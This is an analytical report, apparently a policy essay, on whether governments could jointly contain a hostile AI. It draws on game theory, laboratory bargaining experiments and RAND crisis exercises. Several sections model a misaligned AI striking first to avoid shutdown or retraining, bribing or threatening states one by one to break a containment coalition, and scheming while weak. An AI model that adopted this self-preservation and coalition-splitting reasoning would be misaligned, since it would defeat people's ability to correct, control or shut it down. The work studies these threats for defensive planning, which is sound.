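If fighting broke out, both sides might still want to limit it. Goldstein uses a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. This is an assurance game, and with these numbers each side should limit the war only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

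Human enemies have often solved this problem with focal points, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for options that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to choose them. Examples include stopping at a shoreline and not using nuclear weapons. These limits work best when both sides give up something similar. An AI may have no cities or civilians that its enemies could spare in return, and its data centres may stand in the middle of human cities.

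Goldstein suggests creating the missing symmetry. One idea, borrowed from the physicist Leo Szilard, is to publish a "price list" that matches, for example, each human city to a cluster of the AI's computers. Another is to give AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a war could be fought over its borders. Both ideas require governments to act together. If one government bombed computers on the list, the AI would have little reason to keep sparing the other governments' cities.

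### Why both sides might strike first

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that humans and a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those people want it to have, would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side can either attack, meaning try to permanently disempower or destroy the other, or refrain. Switching the AI off or retraining it counts as an attack by humans. The table gives the payoffs in the paper's example, with humanity's first.

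| | AI attacks | AI refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| Humanity refrains | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

If the AI attacks, humanity gets 1000 by attacking and nothing by refraining. If the AI refrains, humanity gets 5000 by attacking and 3000 by refraining. Humanity does better by attacking in both cases, and so does the AI. Both therefore attack and get 1000, although each would get 3000 if both refrained. The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on their ranking more than their size.

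Salib and Goldstein trace this order partly to the law. An AI is the property of the company that made it, and a company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The AI can foresee this and so has reason to resist. Threatening it with penalties would add little deterrence, because it already expects to be shut down. Promising never to shut it down wouldn't help much, since people might not keep the promise as the AI grew more capable. A general peace treaty would have no court to enforce it, and there might be nobody left to sue after a breach.

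Their solution is to let AI systems own property, make contracts and bring lawsuits. AI systems and people could then make many small trades that benefit both, and a war would end the trading. Suppose future trade adds 2500 to each side's payoff when neither attacks. Peace is then worth 5500, more than the 5000 from a surprise attack. But attacking is still the best reply to an attack. With these numbers, trade would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and each side would still need some confidence that the other won't attack.

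Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to be free to contract with anyone willing, which might produce billions of agreements. They propose this as law for the period before any conflict, when wide trade would give an AI reasons to stay peaceful. But if the AI became hostile anyway, it would already have customers in many countries who would lose something if it were contained. Governments that wanted the benefits of trade would probably need a way to suspend it everywhere at once. The AI would know this, so it would have less reason to count on the trade lasting.

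### When humanity is many players

The model has one human player. Fearon acknowledges that his own theory treats each state as a unit and sets aside the possibility that leaders enjoy the benefits of war while the population suffers the harm. This simplification matters more for humanity than for a state, because humanity has no government.

Suppose the human player is the laboratory that built the AI. The AI may be the laboratory's most valuable asset, and shutting it down could let a competitor take the lead, so the laboratory gains less from attacking than humanity as a whole would. If the AI still depends on the laboratory for chips and maintenance, it also gains less from attacking. If a lone attack gives either side 2000 in the table instead of 5000, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual attack, and each side should refrain if it thinks the other is more likely than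 not to refrain.

This peace may not last. If the AI learns to run on other companies' machines, a lone attack could again be worth 5000 to it. It would then attack no matter what the laboratory did, and the laboratory, expecting this, would do better to attack too. A laboratory that put off a shutdown for commercial reasons might be using up the time when it had the most power over the AI.

A state has armed forces and can cut off electricity, but it may also have built the AI into its defences and public services. An attack would then harm both, which again makes mutual restraint possible. The state also has reason to hold back because it fears falling behind its rivals during a shutdown.

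When the AI faces many states, it has to consider the chance that at least one of them will attack. Suppose there are fifty, each with an independent 98 per cent chance of keeping a truce. The chance that all fifty keep it is only about 36 per cent, which is below the 50 per cent the AI needs in the last example. If a single attack would hurt the AI as much as a joint one, it therefore strikes first, even though nearly every government would have kept its word. The problem is smaller if only a few states could do it serious harm.

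### Buying off a coalition

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets. In *Naked Exclusion* (1991), Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley described a monopolist that keeps out a cheaper competitor by persuading customers to sign exclusive contracts. The competitor needs a minimum number of free customers to cover its costs. If each customer expects the others to sign, none has a reason to refuse. Segal and Whinston (2000) showed that the monopolist can exclude the competitor more reliably by offering some customers better terms than others, a strategy called divide and conquer. An AI could use the same strategy against states if containing it requires a minimum number of them to take part.

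Suppose three states are trying to contain an AI, and they succeed if at least two of them refuse its offers. Success is worth 10 to every state, including any that signs with the AI. Refusing carries no penalty, and signing brings a bribe of *b*. The table shows what one state gets, depending on what the other two do.

| Number of other states that refuse | If this state refuses | If this state signs |
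|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | *b* |
| One | 10 | *b* |
| Two | 10 | 10 + *b* |

For any bribe between 0 and 10, all three states signing is an equilibrium, because a state that refused alone would give up its bribe without saving the containment. Two states refusing while the third signs and free-rides is also an equilibrium. Each of the two knows that containment would fail without it, and containment is worth 10 to it, which is more than the bribe. The same small offer could therefore break up the coalition or remove only one member, depending on what the states expect of each other.

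A small bribe can be more tempting to a state that trusts the others to refuse. The state's own refusal matters only if exactly one of the other two refuses. If each of them is 95 per cent likely to refuse, independently, the chance that exactly one does is 9.5 per cent, so refusing is worth 0.95 to the state and a bribe of 1 is enough to win it over. If each is only 50 per cent likely to refuse, refusing is worth 5 to the state.

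The AI can get states to sign without relying on their expectations by offering two of them slightly more than 10 each and the third nothing. Each of the two then does better by signing, whatever the others do, because the bribe is worth more to it than containment. The AI spends about 20 to take away a benefit worth 30, and only the third state ends up worse off than if containment had succeeded. Experimenters have tested offers of this kind with people playing for money.

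The AI could pay even less by approaching the states one after another. Call them A, B and C, and suppose everyone knows that the AI would spend up to 25 and sees each answer as it is given. If A refuses, the AI can still buy B and C for slightly more than 10 each, so A's refusal would achieve nothing and A may as well sign for a tiny bribe. The AI then needs one more state. If B refuses, the AI can buy C, so B also signs for almost nothing. These small bribes are enough because the states know the AI could pay the full price if they refused.

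Threats would work similarly. If the AI could convince two states that it would do slightly more than 10 worth of damage to each one that refused, both would sign and it would pay nothing. It would have to carry out the threat only if a state refused. The states would also have to believe that signing would spare them.

### Ways to hold the coalition together

The states could promise each other not to make separate deals, as the allies against Napoleon did in the Treaty of Chaumont. If the bribes are below 10, a bare promise may convince two states that they can rely on each other. The promise does nothing against targeted bribes above 10 unless there is a penalty for breaking it. With a penalty of 5, the AI would have to offer two states slightly more than 15 each, so the total needed to break the coalition would rise from about 20 to about 30. But a state that signs may expect the AI to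 win, and the other states might then be too weak to punish anyone. They could avoid this problem by placing money or other assets under joint control before the crisis.

Openness about offers has mixed effects. If the bribes are small, publishing them could reassure each state that no other has received a better one. If two states have received bribes above 10, both will sign even if everyone knows about the bribes. When the AI approaches states in turn, B gives in partly because it can see that A has signed. States would do better to report offers immediately but answer them together, after they have had time to respond to the offers made to one another.

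One such response is compensation. Suppose the AI offers A and B 11 each. State C, which has no offer, could pay A 2 to refuse its bribe. A would then get 12 instead of 11, C would get 8 instead of nothing, and containment would succeed without B. The AI could raise its bids, but if all three states could bargain freely among themselves, it would have to offer each of them more than 15, or more than 45 altogether. The two states that refuse give up their bribes but secure 30 for the group, so the group should hold out unless two bribes together exceed 30.

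Compensation is the most effective of these remedies in the example, but real states would find it hard to arrange. Governments would have reason to exaggerate their claims, as with payments for closing data centres, and one might invent an offer from the AI. The AI might also offer something that no ally could match, such as a rival's military secrets. A state might sign with the AI before the others had agreed on who should pay.

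The states could also give one negotiator the sole right to deal with the AI. The negotiator would count the losses of all three, so the AI would have to offer more than 30 for the whole group instead of about 20 for two of its members. The states would still have to agree on how to divide a payment and win approval at home, and the AI would have to deceive only one negotiator. The arrangement would fail if governments could still make secret deals with the AI, or if a company with large data centres could make its own.

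### Whether promises would be believable

The example assumes that the AI pays at once. If it promises to pay after containment fails, states should discount the promise heavily, because by then the AI would be stronger and need them less. A state that saw only a 20 per cent chance of payment would want a promise of more than 50, instead of 10. An AI that expected to control most of the world's resources could promise 50 as easily as 10, but the larger promise wouldn't give it more reason to pay.

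The AI would have some reason to keep its early promises, because if it cheated the first state that signed, the others would notice and might refuse. This reason would disappear once it had enough states on its side, so the last to sign would be in the most danger. States should worry more about offers of payment in advance, such as money or working software, than about promises, because accepting them wouldn't require trusting the AI to deliver later, though the software might still contain a backdoor.

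States may also be unsure who has made the promise. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* raises the question of whether a deal with one instance of a model would bind the others. If a hostile AI existed as thousands of copies, one copy might negotiate honestly with a government while another attacked that government. The AI, like the states, would then have to keep a coalition together.

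People's promises would also be hard to believe. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls human credibility the central bottleneck. It concerns "schemers", AI systems that hide their real aims while they are still too weak to take over. It proposes that a developer pay such a system for help by donating to a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could check whether the AI had kept its side of the bargain. The AI would then rely more on the trustees than on the developer.

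Transformer describes one experiment on whether such payments change behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, let the company's model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want to do. They sometimes also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model took the deals more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers paid the $4,000. But the offer of money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objection to Fish. One experiment with an older model under its developer's control is weak evidence about an AI that has escaped.

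Researchers also routinely deceive AI systems to test them, which gives an AI reason to suspect that any offer is another test. Transformer reports a proposal that developers attach a credible "honest" tag to real situations and compensate systems they have deceived. States would face the further problem that an honest government can't guarantee how the others will act. A coalition that could stop its members from making separate deals with the AI could probably also stop them from breaking a truce, which might make humanity's promises more credible.

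### Whether negotiating would be wise

The simplest argument for negotiating is that it could avoid the damage of a war. Talks might also reveal that the AI wanted something easy to grant. The law professor Peter Salib made a related point to Transformer about AI systems denied every peaceful way to pursue their goals: "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one."

Deals look most promising with weaker AI systems. Redwood Research focuses on systems with at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such a system can expect to be replaced by more capable successors that may not share its goals, so it might accept a modest reward for revealing security flaws or the signals that AI systems use to collude. A more powerful AI that always wants more resources might ignore any offer short of a large share of the future. By the time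 states were debating how to contain a hostile AI, the best opportunity for a deal with that system may have passed, but they could still try to divide their opponents by seeking help from other AI systems.

One objection is that a settlement both sides prefer to war could still be terrible for people. If the AI has a 90 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, people can expect a settlement to leave them with between 8 and 28 per cent of what they had before the AI appeared. If the AI is certain to win, they can get no more than the war would destroy. Optimists reply that advanced AI could make the economy so much larger that a small share would be worth more than everything people have now. But growth takes time, and people would need food, land and energy immediately, perhaps just when the AI most wanted them for its own expansion. The prospect of a settlement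 is therefore a poor reason to take more risks in building such a system, although once it exists, people have to compare a bad settlement with a war.

Another objection is that the AI could use the talks to grow stronger, learn about its opponents and look for governments willing to defect. Rewarding it for stopping an attack might encourage it to attack again, or encourage another AI to attack. Transformer raises a similar worry about paying AI systems for evidence of their own past scheming, since they might scheme in order to have something to sell. States could reduce these dangers by keeping containment in place during the talks, refusing to give the AI computing power in exchange, and preferring small exchanges they can check to large promises about the future.

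The terms would also depend on how well people could fight. Suppose the AI has a 90 per cent chance of defeating divided states but only an even chance against a united coalition. If war would again destroy a fifth of the resources, people could expect to keep between 8 and 28 per cent of the resources if divided, and between 40 and 60 per cent if united. A credible plan for joint containment could therefore benefit governments even if they hoped never to use it.

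## Laboratory experiments on groups facing a common threat

Researchers often can't predict from theory whether governments would unite, because an assurance game has two equilibria and the payoffs don't determine which one people will reach. They can at least observe what volunteers do in such games when they stand to lose real money. Most of these experiments were designed to study climate change or competition between firms, so applying them to a hostile AI requires some interpretation.

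### Paying to avoid a probable disaster

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) introduced a much-copied design in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, the players keep what they have left, and the researchers spend the fund on a newspaper advertisement about the climate. If it falls short, the players lose their remaining money with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

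Each player's equal share of the target is €20. The table compares paying that share with contributing nothing, for players who care only about their average winnings.

| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Each player's expected result if nobody contributes | Each player's result if everyone contributes €20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | €36 | €20 |
| 50 per cent | €20 | €20 |
| 90 per cent | €4 | €20 |

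At 10 per cent, such players should keep their money. At 90 per cent, they should want the group to succeed, but contributing is worthwhile only if the others also contribute enough, so the game resembles an assurance game.

Most groups missed the target. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated the 90 per cent version, reports that only about half the groups reached the target even at that risk. The rest failed although success would have left each player with about five times as much on average. The players also knew both the target and the risk, whereas governments facing a hostile AI would know neither.

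The 10 per cent version matters too, because governments would disagree about the danger. Suppose five players have contributed €100 between them and the sixth can complete the fund by paying €20. If the sixth believes that failure carries a 90 per cent risk, paying is better because it leaves €20 instead of an expected €4. If the sixth believes the risk is only 10 per cent, refusing is better, with an expected €36. A sceptical government might reason the same way even if it fully trusted its partners, so better evidence of the danger could do more to persuade it than better guarantees that they would contribute.

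### Unequal players and non-binding pledges

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) added inequality and communication to the game in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*. They recruited 240 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and set the risk at 50 per cent. A computer made the contributions in the first three rounds. In the equal groups, it took €2 a round from every player. In the unequal groups, it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, so the "poor" players had €28 left when they began choosing their own contributions and the "rich" ones still had €40. In half the groups, players also made non-binding pledges after rounds 3 and 7, announcing how much they meant to contribute.

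| Groups that reached the target | Equal players | Unequal players |
|---|---|---|
| Without pledges | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| With pledges | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Tavoni and colleagues describe the effect of communication, in the form of pledges, as dramatic, which is a somewhat strong word for an experiment with ten groups in each condition. Across equal and unequal groups, 13 of 20 succeeded with pledges and 7 of 20 without them. Chance would produce a gap at least that large in favour of pledges about 6 per cent of the time. The evidence on inequality is weaker. Twelve of 20 equal groups succeeded, compared with 8 of 20 unequal ones, and chance would produce a gap at least that large in favour of equal groups about 17 per cent of the time.

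The players mostly kept their pledges. In the last three rounds, unequal groups pledged an average of €32.60 and contributed €31.80, while equal groups pledged €29.60 and contributed €30. This fits the theory of assurance games, in which players who want joint action have no reason to lie about joining it, though a government that secretly hoped to free-ride would have a reason to lie.

The payoffs explain some of the unequal groups' difficulty. If everyone contributed €2 in each remaining round, a rich player would finish with €26 and a poor one with €14. But a poor player could also expect €14, half of €28, if nobody contributed anything more. An equal split of the remaining cost therefore gave the poor no expected gain. In the groups that succeeded, the rich made up the difference, and both kinds of player contributed about €20 over the whole game. In the groups that failed, the rich contributed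 €12.83 on average and the poor €18.17.

Rich players in successful groups also gave more early on, contributing an average of €3.17 in the first free round, against €2.06 in failing groups. Tavoni and colleagues conclude that early leadership by the rich is instrumental to success. But the experiment randomly assigned wealth and pledges, not generosity, so early giving may partly reflect how cooperative a group's members already were. Opinions about fairness followed self-interest. When asked afterwards whether the rich should contribute more, 90 per cent of poor players agreed, compared with 62 per cent of rich players.

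In an AI crisis, a small state that depends on foreign servers could be in the position of the poor players, since it might lose everything it hoped to protect in a shutdown that looked equal for all states. A richer state that wanted its help would probably have to offer backup services or money at the start. A promise to compensate it later would be less persuasive, because the small state would be deciding during the first days.

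### When nobody knows how much is enough

Players in these games know that €120 will avert disaster, but governments wouldn't know how many data centres they had to close to stop a hostile AI from recovering. Barrett and Dannenberg studied uncertain thresholds of this kind in 2012, and other experimenters have since. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* summarises these experiments as finding that groups can coordinate effectively when they know the threshold, but that coordination collapses and disaster is almost guaranteed when the threshold is uncertain.

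An example based on the 90 per cent game shows why. Suppose the target is equally likely to be anywhere between €60 and €180, a range invented for the example, and the players learn it only at the end. Five players contribute €20 each. If the sixth does the same, the fund holds €120 and reaches the target half the time. The sixth player then has a 55 per cent chance of keeping €20, which is worth €11 on average. If the sixth contributes nothing, the fund holds €100 and reaches the target a third of the time. The sixth player then has a 40 per cent chance of keeping €40, which is worth €16 on average.

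With a known target of €120, the same refusal would have been worth only €4, because it would have made failure certain. An uncertain target removes this penalty, because each euro then makes disaster only slightly less likely. Everyone shares that benefit, so the players have a reason to free-ride. If all six contribute equally, self-interested players in this example would give at most about €12 each, and the fund would then fall short 88 per cent of the time. They would each do about twice as well if they all contributed €20.

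Uncertainty about the AI could turn an assurance game into a free-riding problem, which reassurance alone won't solve. Governments could respond by agreeing on a definite target, such as a list of facilities that everyone must close, even if engineers can't prove that it is the right one. The list would make each refusal visible and easier to punish. But governments would see each closure as decisive only if they believed the list was right, and if it was too short, they might stop before the AI was contained.

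*Threshold uncertainty* also reports that groups cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold. If experts believe that a hostile AI could pass a point after which nobody could contain it, they would do well to tell governments, even if they can't say where that point is.

### From students to governments

The players in these games risk tens of euros that the experimenters gave them. A government would risk far more by failing, but it would also give up far more by contributing, so it's unclear whether higher stakes would increase or reduce cooperation. Rivalry probably makes cooperation harder for states than for these players. Rival states have reason to want each other to fall behind, which anonymous students mostly lack, and in theory even modest rivalry can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

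These experiments also overstate the chances of success in tasks that one state can ruin. In the collective-risk game, if one player contributes nothing, the other five can still reach €120 by paying €24 each. If closing computing power to an AI is a weakest-link task, the other states can't make up for one that stays open. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that letting players share their feelings and expectations improved results, even in culturally mixed groups, but did not sway genuine free riders. The improvement came from cooperative players, who became better at persevering when contributions had fallen behind. In a weakest-link task, their perseverance could not make up for a free rider.

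Governments also act on behalf of other people, and Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, moved the design closer to this situation by dividing groups of 18 players into six "countries" of three. In game theory, a player using an extortionate strategy does less than a fair share, but the others are still better off making up the difference than refusing. A group can still reach its target when players behave this way. This suggests that a coalition against an AI could succeed but leave some members resentful of making up for others who had bargained harder, and that resentment could matter if containment had to last for months.

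### An opponent that makes separate offers

The threat in the collective-risk game is a random number, but a hostile AI could try to buy off members of the group. A few economists have studied how people respond to an opponent who does this. *Naked exclusion in the lab* (Boone, Müller and Suetens, 2011) tested the theory of exclusive contracts with 198 students in Copenhagen. One player is a seller who wants to keep out a cheaper competitor, and two others are buyers. The competitor can enter the market only if both buyers refuse to sign an exclusive contract. In this report's analogy, the seller stands for the AI, the buyers for two states, and the competitor's entry for successful containment.

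If both buyers refuse, each gets 500 points. If either signs, each gets 165, and anyone who signed also gets the payment the seller offered. Each buyer therefore loses 335 points, before any payment, if either signs. The seller gets 500 points minus any payments if at least one buyer signs, and 50 if neither does. It can therefore profit from paying one buyer more than 335 points, but not from paying both that much.

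Each student played one of four versions of the game for twenty rounds, with changing partners. In one version, the seller had to make both buyers the same offer. In another, the seller could make them different offers at the same time. In the other two, the seller approached the buyers in turn, and the second buyer knew whether the first had signed. The amount of the first offer was public in one of these and secret in the other.

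| Seller's offers | Predicted rate of success for the seller | Actual rate | Predicted cost of success (points) | Actual average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same offer to both | 0 to 100 per cent | 53 per cent | 0 to 450 | 286 |
| Different offers, made together | 100 per cent | 59 per cent | 0 to 336 | 254 |
| In turn, first offer public | 100 per cent | 81 per cent | 0 or 1 | 248 |
| In turn, first offer secret | 100 per cent | 74 per cent | 0 or 1 | 261 |

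The buyers resisted more than the theory predicts. They made the seller pay heavily even when it approached them in turn, which should have cost it almost nothing. As the theory predicts, though, approaching the buyers in turn was the seller's most effective method. Boone and colleagues had run an earlier version in which the same students first played with equal offers. In that version, approaching buyers in turn helped the seller only when the first offer was secret. Boone and colleagues think the students' relatively good results in the first game may have raised their expectations for the next. Governments that had already cooperated successfully might likewise be harder to divide.

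According to the theory, the first buyer should accept any offer, since the seller can always buy off the second. In practice, first buyers almost never accepted offers of 35 points or less, and they accepted offers between 136 and 235 points only about 60 per cent of the time. Boone and colleagues compare this to the ultimatum game, in which people often reject a small share of the money even though this leaves them with nothing.

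Refusing was a sound decision, though pride may also explain some of the refusals. When the first offer was public and the first buyer refused it, the second buyer signed only 51 per cent of the time. A first buyer who refused could therefore expect about 329 points, which made it worth refusing any offer below about 164. The seller often failed to sign the second buyer because it offered too little. After a refusal, it offered the second buyer more than 335 points in only 64 per cent of cases, probably because offering that much would have left it little profit.

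A hostile AI might not hesitate in this way. If it was fighting to survive, it would have no profit to protect and would give the second state whatever it demanded, as long as the AI had the means. The early refusals would then achieve nothing. The experiment's sellers were students, and their success rate rose only slightly over twenty rounds. An AI that could study each government's past negotiations would probably learn faster.

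Sellers who could make different offers to two buyers at the same time earned less when they tried to buy one outright. In about 27 per cent of cases, they made one buyer an irresistible offer and offered the other almost nothing, which earned them 119 points on average. All other pairs of offers earned an average of 183, because moderate payments often led at least one buyer to sign out of fear that the other would. Buyers in this version accepted only 34 per cent of individual offers, but the seller needed only one signature. A 2010 experiment by A. M. Smith, which Boone and colleagues summarise, found that sellers did better when they needed fewer signatures. A containment plan that could survive a few defections would give an AI less to gain from spreading suspicion.

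In *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2009) found that a seller who had to make equal offers succeeded less often and offered more when the buyers could talk to each other. When the buyers could talk, a seller free to make different offers succeeded more often than one limited to equal offers. Boone and colleagues point out in their summary of the experiment that the seller had no such advantage when the buyers couldn't talk. Sellers who could make different offers also used divide-and-conquer offers more often when the buyers could talk. A natural explanation is that once buyers agree to refuse moderate offers, the seller has to buy one of them off. Talking would then raise the price of breaking a coalition, but an opponent rich enough to pay could still break it.

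Experiments have produced mixed results on secrecy. Landeo and Spier found that secret offers reduced the seller's power to profit from exclusion, but Boone and colleagues found no significant effect from hiding the first offer. There is therefore little laboratory evidence so far for making governments publish the AI's offers. The evidence is stronger for bringing in others who would benefit from resistance. In a follow-up, *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure*, Landeo and Spier (2012) added a player in the role of the competitor. Buyers who could communicate with this player were better at coordinating on the outcome they preferred. A country that had received no offer from the AI could play a similar role by keeping in touch with those that had.

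The buyers in Copenhagen could not talk to or pay each other, so the experiment left out compensation, the most effective remedy in the theoretical three-state example. The stakes were also tiny. The 335 points that separated success from failure were worth 6.7 Danish kroner, or about 90 euro cents. People may find it easier to refuse a bribe on principle when so little money is at stake.

### Whether a common enemy unites people

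All these experiments take the players' attitudes to one another as given, but a hostile AI might change them. The idea that a common enemy brings people together has some support in social psychology. Under the common ingroup identity model, people treat outsiders better once they see them as members of a larger shared group, and a non-human opponent could make humanity that group. But realistic group conflict theory holds that groups become more hostile when they compete for scarce resources, and an AI could make resources scarcer.

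Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) tested these predictions in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, which reports six studies with more than 3,000 participants. In one, 323 people read an article that described robots either as taking over human jobs or as a passing fad. Out of four groups, those who read that robots were taking over named an average of 0.38 that they would refuse to live near, compared with 0.59 for the others. The difference was small and only just statistically significant. The study had no neutral article, so the reassuring article could have raised prejudice instead of the alarming one reducing it.

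In another study, 599 people rated how they would feel about having immigrants and members of other minorities in roles such as their doctor or their child's spouse. Half of them also rated a humanoid robot for the same roles, and this half scored the human groups about 8 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half did. Jackson and colleagues attribute this to a stronger sense of common humanity. A simpler explanation is that almost anyone seems more acceptable in these roles when compared with a robot. If so, the effect might not carry over to decisions that don't involve comparing people with machines.

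The study closest to actual cooperation asked 729 people to divide imaginary bonuses among the workers of a future community. When all the workers were human, participants gave Black workers $4.67 less on average than white workers. When some of the workers were robots, the gap was $1.29. The change for Asian workers was not significant. The robots in this study lived peacefully beside the humans.

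Two further studies tested whether a sense of common humanity explained the results. In both, participants prompted to think about robots identified more with other humans, and those who identified more were less prejudiced. But in one, thinking about robots had no overall effect on prejudice. Jackson and colleagues suspect that an absorbing new task distracted participants from the prompt. Across all the studies, they estimate an average effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation, which psychologists would usually call small.

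Robots that take jobs are also a poor proxy for an AI that attacks power grids. A more frightening enemy might unite people more strongly, or it might equally lead them to blame the country that built the AI or suspect their neighbours of making a deal with it. A short experiment also can't show how people react once the harm begins. In data from 37 countries, Jackson and colleagues found that those that automated fastest over 42 years also had larger increases in prejudice, partly because of rising unemployment. They suggest that people who don't realise that machines took their jobs may blame foreigners instead. A hostile AI could benefit from the same mistake if nobody could trace its cyberattack and people blamed another country.

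## Crisis exercises and written scenarios

In a crisis exercise, participants play officials, hear a briefing on an invented emergency and decide how to respond. Their decisions are weak evidence of what governments would do, but the exercises show which questions experienced people ask first. When RAND researchers gave players a cyberattack that might have come from a rogue AI, the players wanted to know above all who was responsible, because the answer determined which countries they could treat as partners.

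### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises simulate a meeting of the US president's most senior national security advisers. Without preparation, ten to sixteen players spend two hours on a two-turn crisis and then recommend a course of action. Smith and colleagues ran their Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, and published the results that October. The table shows who played.

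| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior US officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Seventeen of the 50 players had government experience, including everyone in the fourth group. Three quarters of the third group were junior analysts.

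In the first turn, an attack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is behind them. In the second turn, set a week later, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

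All four groups discussed whether China was involved. If it was, players regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, players thought the United States would have to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They saw that the United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

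An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose the US government thinks that either a rogue AI or China is responsible, and values its options as follows.

| | A rogue AI is responsible | China is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with China | 10 | −10 |
| Mobilise against China | −20 | 5 |
| Take only precautions at home | 2 | 2 |

The government does best to cooperate if it puts the chance of a rogue AI above 60 per cent, and to mobilise if it puts the chance below 12 per cent. Between those figures, it does best to take precautions and keep investigating.

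The players looked for what they called "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever was responsible for the attack. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps would gain time, but other countries might not see all of them as harmless. A Chinese government that knew it was innocent could see sudden work on American military command systems as preparation for war.

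China would also have to reach the same conclusion about the attacker. It might suspect that an AI built in the United States was an American weapon, or that the story of a rogue AI was a trick to get inspectors into its data centres. The exercise's designers avoided this problem by telling players in the second turn that a rogue AI was responsible. The results therefore show what American players want once they are sure of this, but not how two rivals would come to agree on it.

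Arnold, Doll and colleagues (2026) ran seven RAND games in which China exploited American anger about AI, first through an information campaign and then through physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to identify the culprit in time to act, even though it was a state, and found that the United States and its allies lacked ways to attribute an attack jointly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise that combined a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory with signs of foreign interference. One participant concluded that no plan or manual existed for such a situation.

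### Allies, the public and the AI itself

After learning that AI agents were responsible, all four Robot Insurgency groups considered international cooperation vital, including with China. They wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before any crisis, which the two governments have since begun to set up. They also wanted ready-made plans for bringing other countries together, since diplomats would have little time to start from nothing. One group noted that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials might not be able to trust a call from an ally. Even a shutdown at home could depend on foreign companies, because many of the robots might be imports.

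The players also asked for ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the emergency. This is sensible, but it would make cooperation harder. Deterrence works partly by keeping forces visible and ready, and China would see those forces while American diplomats were asking for its help.

Two of the groups discussed the public. In the first turn they mainly wanted to prevent panic, and in the second they considered what people might do for themselves. Some players thought civilians could help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Neither group settled the question, but both agreed that the government would need an effective message either way.

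All four groups wanted to attack the AI, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Players also wanted to understand the AI's motives so that they could communicate with it, but the designers had made it silent. The exercise therefore left out bargaining almost completely, and players never had to worry that the AI would offer one country a separate deal.

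### Who leads, and what others can refuse

In another RAND exercise, players disagreed about China even though there had been no attack. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. In it, China begins a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and then an American company claims to have built it and asks for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to slow China down or speed up American work. Those who worried most about safety would give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Better attribution wouldn't have settled this dispute, which was partly about relative gains.

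The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs a tabletop game with players representing governments and AI companies, and one acting for the AIs. One participant has described two of these games. In the first, a US government that was unusually worried about AI led an international agreement to pause its development, and the humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was worried and competent, the United States behaved roughly as the players expected it would in reality, and the AIs won easily.

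The participant attributes the outcomes to bargaining power. In the first game, the United States could expect to win the AI race if talks failed, though at some risk of an AI takeover. China therefore had reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. Even its economic partners, such as Brazil, wouldn't support a Chinese counterproposal because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the second game, the leading country didn't fear a takeover, so China had nothing to offer it.

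If this is right, one state may be able to prevent a shared response without being able to produce one alone. But two games are weak evidence. They differed in more than which country led, and one organiser thought China could have pushed harder for a deal. The second game also began only about nine months before superintelligence arrived, which gave China little time.

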